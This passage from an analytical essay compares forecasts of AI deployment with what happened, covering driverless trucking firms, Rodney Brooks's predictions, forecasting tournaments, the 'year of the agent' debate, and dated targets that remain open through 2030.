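Neither the date for trucks nor the date for surgery has passed. Trucks now drive themselves on some motorways, but they aren't yet cheaper than human drivers. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* reports that the industry expects to match conventional costs by 2028, so the researchers' date for trucks may be only a little early. A robot has performed one stage of an operation on pig organs outside the body, but that result is consistent with almost any date for surgery.

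A median date is also hard to get badly wrong, because it implies a 50 per cent chance that the event will happen by that year. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then.

In later editions of the survey, the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's edition. Their median date for machines able to take over every occupation was 2116. A job is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Many respondents may have answered the occupation question by estimating when machines would be adopted, even though the survey told them not to.

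### Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He dated many of them "no earlier than" a given year because he thought other people's dates were far too early.

Brooks expected the first driverless taxi service in a large American city, with limited areas, weather and hours, no earlier than 2022. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began charging for such rides in San Francisco that year. Brooks expected a service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, so on a plain reading he was eight years too pessimistic. He could reply that passengers sometimes have to walk to a suitable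 stopping place, and that people still assist the cars remotely.

One of his logistics predictions is still open. He predicted that robots that carry a parcel the last ten yards from a vehicle into a house would not be in service before 2028. In current driverless delivery services, a courier or the customer usually does this part.

A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens before it, so a forecaster who picks late dates will look good when everybody else is too optimistic. Brooks's list is still unusually useful because he described each event in enough detail for a reader to disagree with how he scored it.

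### How far Aurora's dates moved

Aurora's launch is a good test of a company's forecasts about itself, since Aurora repeatedly announced dates and then launched. In August 2022 it postponed its service by a year to late 2024, blaming parts shortages, according to WITF's *Pennsylvania-based Aurora delays launch of self-driving trucking, citing supply shortages* (2022). Aurora (2023) repeated the new date the following winter. In October 2024 it moved the launch to April 2025, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April*.

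| Date of forecast | What Aurora expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2022 | Launch in late 2023 | Launch 16 months late |
| August 2022 | Launch in late 2024 | Launch four months late |
| October 2024 | Launch in April 2025 | First driverless run on 27 April |
| October 2024 | "Tens" of driverless trucks by the end of 2025 | Five reported in October 2025 |
| October 2025 | Trucks without observers in the second quarter of 2026 | New trucks launched on 22 July 2026 |
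| May 2026 | More than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 | 20 to 30 reported in October |

Aurora's forecasts of its launch date were fairly accurate once it had a clear plan. In August 2022 it forecast a date more than two years ahead and was wrong by only four months. Its forecasts of fleet size were much less accurate. By October 2025, Aurora expected to have ten driverless trucks at the end of the year, according to Transport Topics, fewer than the "tens" it had forecast. A launch needs only one truck, but a large fleet also needs factories, spare parts and customers.

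Aurora's record makes the industry's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because Aurora survived and some of its competitors did not. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) calls the sector in the early 2020s a "graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". Waymo gave up developing trucks in 2023, and TuSimple left the American market soon afterwards, so their forecasts never came true. The Canadian company Waabi said in 2024 that it would put driverless trucks on the road in 2025, but in October 2026 Volvo (2026) announced that the trucks it runs with Waabi were carrying customers' freight with an observer still in the driver's seat.

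### Verdicts on the year of the agent

Looking back at 2025, Newport concluded that agents had not met the forecasts. His best example is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to operate websites for its users. It once spent fourteen minutes trying unsuccessfully to choose from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport wrote that nothing like the programming agents had appeared for other kinds of work.

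Newport also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said on a podcast in October 2025 that there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry". Karpathy preferred to speak of the decade of the agent. He disagreed with the industry about how quickly agents would develop, while Gary Marcus thinks that language models will never deliver what the companies promised. Newport therefore overstates the similarity when he presents Karpathy as implicitly agreeing with Marcus.

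Altman had said that agents might change work in 2025, and in programming they did. Programming accounted for about half of the agent activity in Anthropic's logs. Newport concedes that agents had become good at it but credits this to "previous years". However, Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched its Codex agent that May. Karpathy himself wrote in January 2026 that he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80 per cent to agents in December.

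Readers made similar points under Newport's article. One had expected 2025 to be the year of AI agents but thought it had been only the year of coding agents. Another withdrew their agreement with Newport after trying to make sense of OpenClaw, a free agent program from November 2025 that can run on a home computer. Deployments in 2026, such as trucks without observers and first prescriptions for acne, also suggest that Newport was too quick to say nobody knows how to build such systems. But they came too late for the 2025 forecasts, and his verdict on that year is broadly right for healthcare and freight, apart from some office work at companies such as C.H. Robinson.

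### Late on benchmarks, early on deployment

A popular theory is that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do in tests and overestimate what it will do at work. The best evidence for the first half comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) answered questions about long-term dangers and nearer events. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 near-term questions were known.

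Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above expectations on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge, and on QuALITY, which tests reading of long texts. The superforecasters did worse than the experts. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, giving the two forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

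Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. So the superforecasters' general skill didn't carry over to AI, perhaps because they rely on how fast things have changed in the past.

The institute's newer panel is also more cautious in its forecasts than the leaders of AI companies, who warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is imminent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those warnings.

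The second half of the theory has weaker support. Hinton, Waabi, Aurora's early forecasts and the sellers of agents all fit it. But almost all the forecasters who expected deployment too soon were describing their own field or product, whereas the institute rewarded its participants for accuracy. A fair test would have the same disinterested people forecast both.

The little evidence of that kind is mixed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but it could do so several years earlier. Their date for trucks still looks roughly right. Driverless taxis arrived earlier than Brooks predicted. In the institute's tournament, participants expected green hydrogen to become cheap sooner than it did, which suggests that people with no stake in the outcome can also be too hopeful about technologies that companies must build and install. Some of the apparent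 pattern may reflect who makes forecasts about deployment and why.

### Why deployment took longer than sellers expected

The competing explanations for the gap between the forecasts and the record are unreliable software, law and liability, the cost of fitting AI into existing work, and the sellers' incentives. One way to weigh the first three is to find cases where one of those obstacles was absent and check whether deployment followed.

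Texas had allowed driverless trucks since 2017, but Aurora needed until 2025 to satisfy itself that its trucks were safe enough. Utah waived its ban on unlicensed practice in October 2025, but Doctronic's doctors were still approving every prescription renewal the following August. Removing a legal barrier therefore doesn't bring autonomy by itself. It is still necessary for prescribing, because without the waiver Doctronic could not plan for its doctors to stop approving renewals.

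Clinics rarely used the autonomous eye test even though it was legal and had done well in trials, probably because of the cost of equipment and staff time. This supports Hay's point that an organisation may not be ready for software that works.

Agents spread fastest where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, as in freight quotes and programming. Mistakes in prescribing and motorway driving can be serious and are harder to spot, so a company has to prove in advance that they are rare. Trucking companies seem to have spent most of their time on that proof rather than on the basic ability to drive. Unreliability is therefore the best general explanation, provided it includes the difficulty of showing that a system is reliable.

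Not every delay fits these categories. The truck maker Paccar asked for observers in its vehicles soon after Aurora's launch, and Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* reports that Paccar still has no plan to remove them. Texas doesn't require the observers, and Aurora considers its system safe without them. Liability may be part of the reason, since crash victims could sue Paccar.

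The sellers' incentives help explain why so many forecasts were early, though not why deployment was slow. Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million, according to Transport Topics. A company in that position depends on investors who believe growth is near. FleetOwner's *Einride eyes $250M in ’27 revenues, cash flow milestone the year after* (2026) reports that Aurora expected its revenue to reach a pace of about $80 million a year by the end of 2026, ten times the rate of that quarter. But optimism isn't always commercial. Hinton, who was mainly an academic but also worked for Google at the time, had far less to gain from his remark about radiologists than Aurora has from its targets.

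### Whether better AI will remove the delays

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the delays to last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took decades to redesign whole factories around many small motors.

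In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program from the health-records company Epic that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital system.

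Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepts that companies need a lot of tedious work to fit today's AI into their business, but he expects AI soon to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee, using the same software and reading the same messages. Companies would then have little to rebuild. They might even skip the weaker models, so most of the economic effect would arrive suddenly.

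The two accounts differ over which delays can be shortened by more capable AI. Such AI should reduce the cost of integration, because an agent that can use a website as a person does won't need the special connections that Hay found missing, and it can write any that are still necessary. Karpathy's change of habit took about a month and didn't need a committee's approval. Even in trucking, expansion may go faster than the first launch did. FreightWaves reports that Volvo and Aurora opened their Dallas-to-Oklahoma City route in four to six weeks, though with a safety driver aboard.

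Other delays have little to do with how capable the software is. Checking whether patients are well a year after an AI renewed their prescriptions takes a year. Aurora's trucks would have to drive about 170 million miles to show directly that they cause no more deaths than other trucks, and a better driving system would still have to cover that distance. Regulators could make the political choice to accept less evidence.

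Aschenbrenner's account therefore looks stronger for freight offices and hospital billing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's for prescribing and heavy trucks. If clinics still use agents mainly to draft documents several years after agents can do a clerk's whole job, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption will have been right about office work too.

Panels of forecasters tend to expect slow progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, participants estimated when AI would outperform the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happened this century. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. People with similar backgrounds predicted that AI would reach benchmark results much later than it did, so these dates could well be too late. But the dates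 concern whole occupations, and Hinton expected too much of AI when he made a prediction of that kind.

### Forecasts still waiting for an answer

Several companies have now published targets with dates, and most are precise enough to check. The "what would settle it" column adds details the companies left out.

| Forecast | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: 200 driverless trucks in operation | End of 2026 | A count of trucks hauling paid loads with nobody in the front seats |
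| Kodiak: driverless long-haul service | End of 2026 | Regular paid trips on a public motorway with no observer |
| Volvo: no safety drivers in its Texas trucks | End of March 2027 | The same test, on trucks using Aurora's system |
| Volvo: more than 300 autonomous trucks | End of 2027 | A count that separates trucks with and without safety drivers |
| Aurora: 1,000 trucks | End of 2027 | The same count as for 2026 |
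| Gartner: over 40 per cent of agent projects cancelled | End of 2027 | A survey that follows the same projects over time |
| Einride: motorway freight with its own driving system | End of June 2028 | Regular paid trips at motorway speed |
| Gartner: 15 per cent of daily work decisions made by agents | 2028 | An agreed way to count decisions, which doesn't exist |
| Aurora: 30,000 trucks | 2030 | Registrations or reports to regulators |

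Aurora will almost certainly miss the first target if it keeps to its planned rate of production. Its fleet could still grow severalfold in the last two months of the year, so missing the target on 31 December would be weak evidence about 2027.

The target of 30,000 trucks by the end of 2030 is far more ambitious. Starting from 1,000 at the end of 2027, Aurora and its partners would have to build an average of nearly 9,700 a year. Land Line reports that Aurora is building up a capacity of just over 1,000 a year. The haulage company Charger Logistics has agreed to operate 500 of Aurora's trucks, and Paxton mentions a similar agreement with Hirschbach Motor Lines. The two agreements together cover about 3 per cent of the 2030 target.

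Kodiak's target launch date of December 2026 is close. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company tracks the share of claims and evidence in its safety case that it considers materially complete. That share rose about 1.5 points a month, from 84 per cent in February to 93 per cent at the end of August. At that pace it would reach 100 per cent in late January 2027 at the earliest, so Kodiak had to speed up to launch in December. Kodiak AI (2026) nonetheless reaffirmed the target in September. The company says the remaining work is mainly final engineering checks, which could go faster than the earlier work or uncover a fault that takes months to fix.

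Volvo's first date depends partly on Aurora, whose software already drives other makers' trucks without a person at the wheel. Sasko Cuklev, who runs Volvo's autonomous road business, told FreightWaves it was better to spend "a couple of extra months" than to rush, which suggests the company would accept a delay. Volvo also calls its current trucks autonomous even though they carry safety drivers, so 300 trucks with safety drivers would technically meet its second target.

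Einride, a Swedish company, has more than 260 electric trucks and only ten autonomous ones, which run at lower speeds than motorway traffic. It expects a fleet of about 800 trucks by the end of 2027, but meeting the 2028 date for motorway driving would be better evidence of progress in autonomy than reaching that fleet size.

Utah has set no date for Doctronic's software to start renewing prescriptions without prior approval, because each stage depends on the results of the one before. The agreement can't run beyond October 2027 unless the two sides negotiate a new one. By then, the company's monthly reports to the state should show whether the software has sent any renewals to a pharmacy before a doctor read them.
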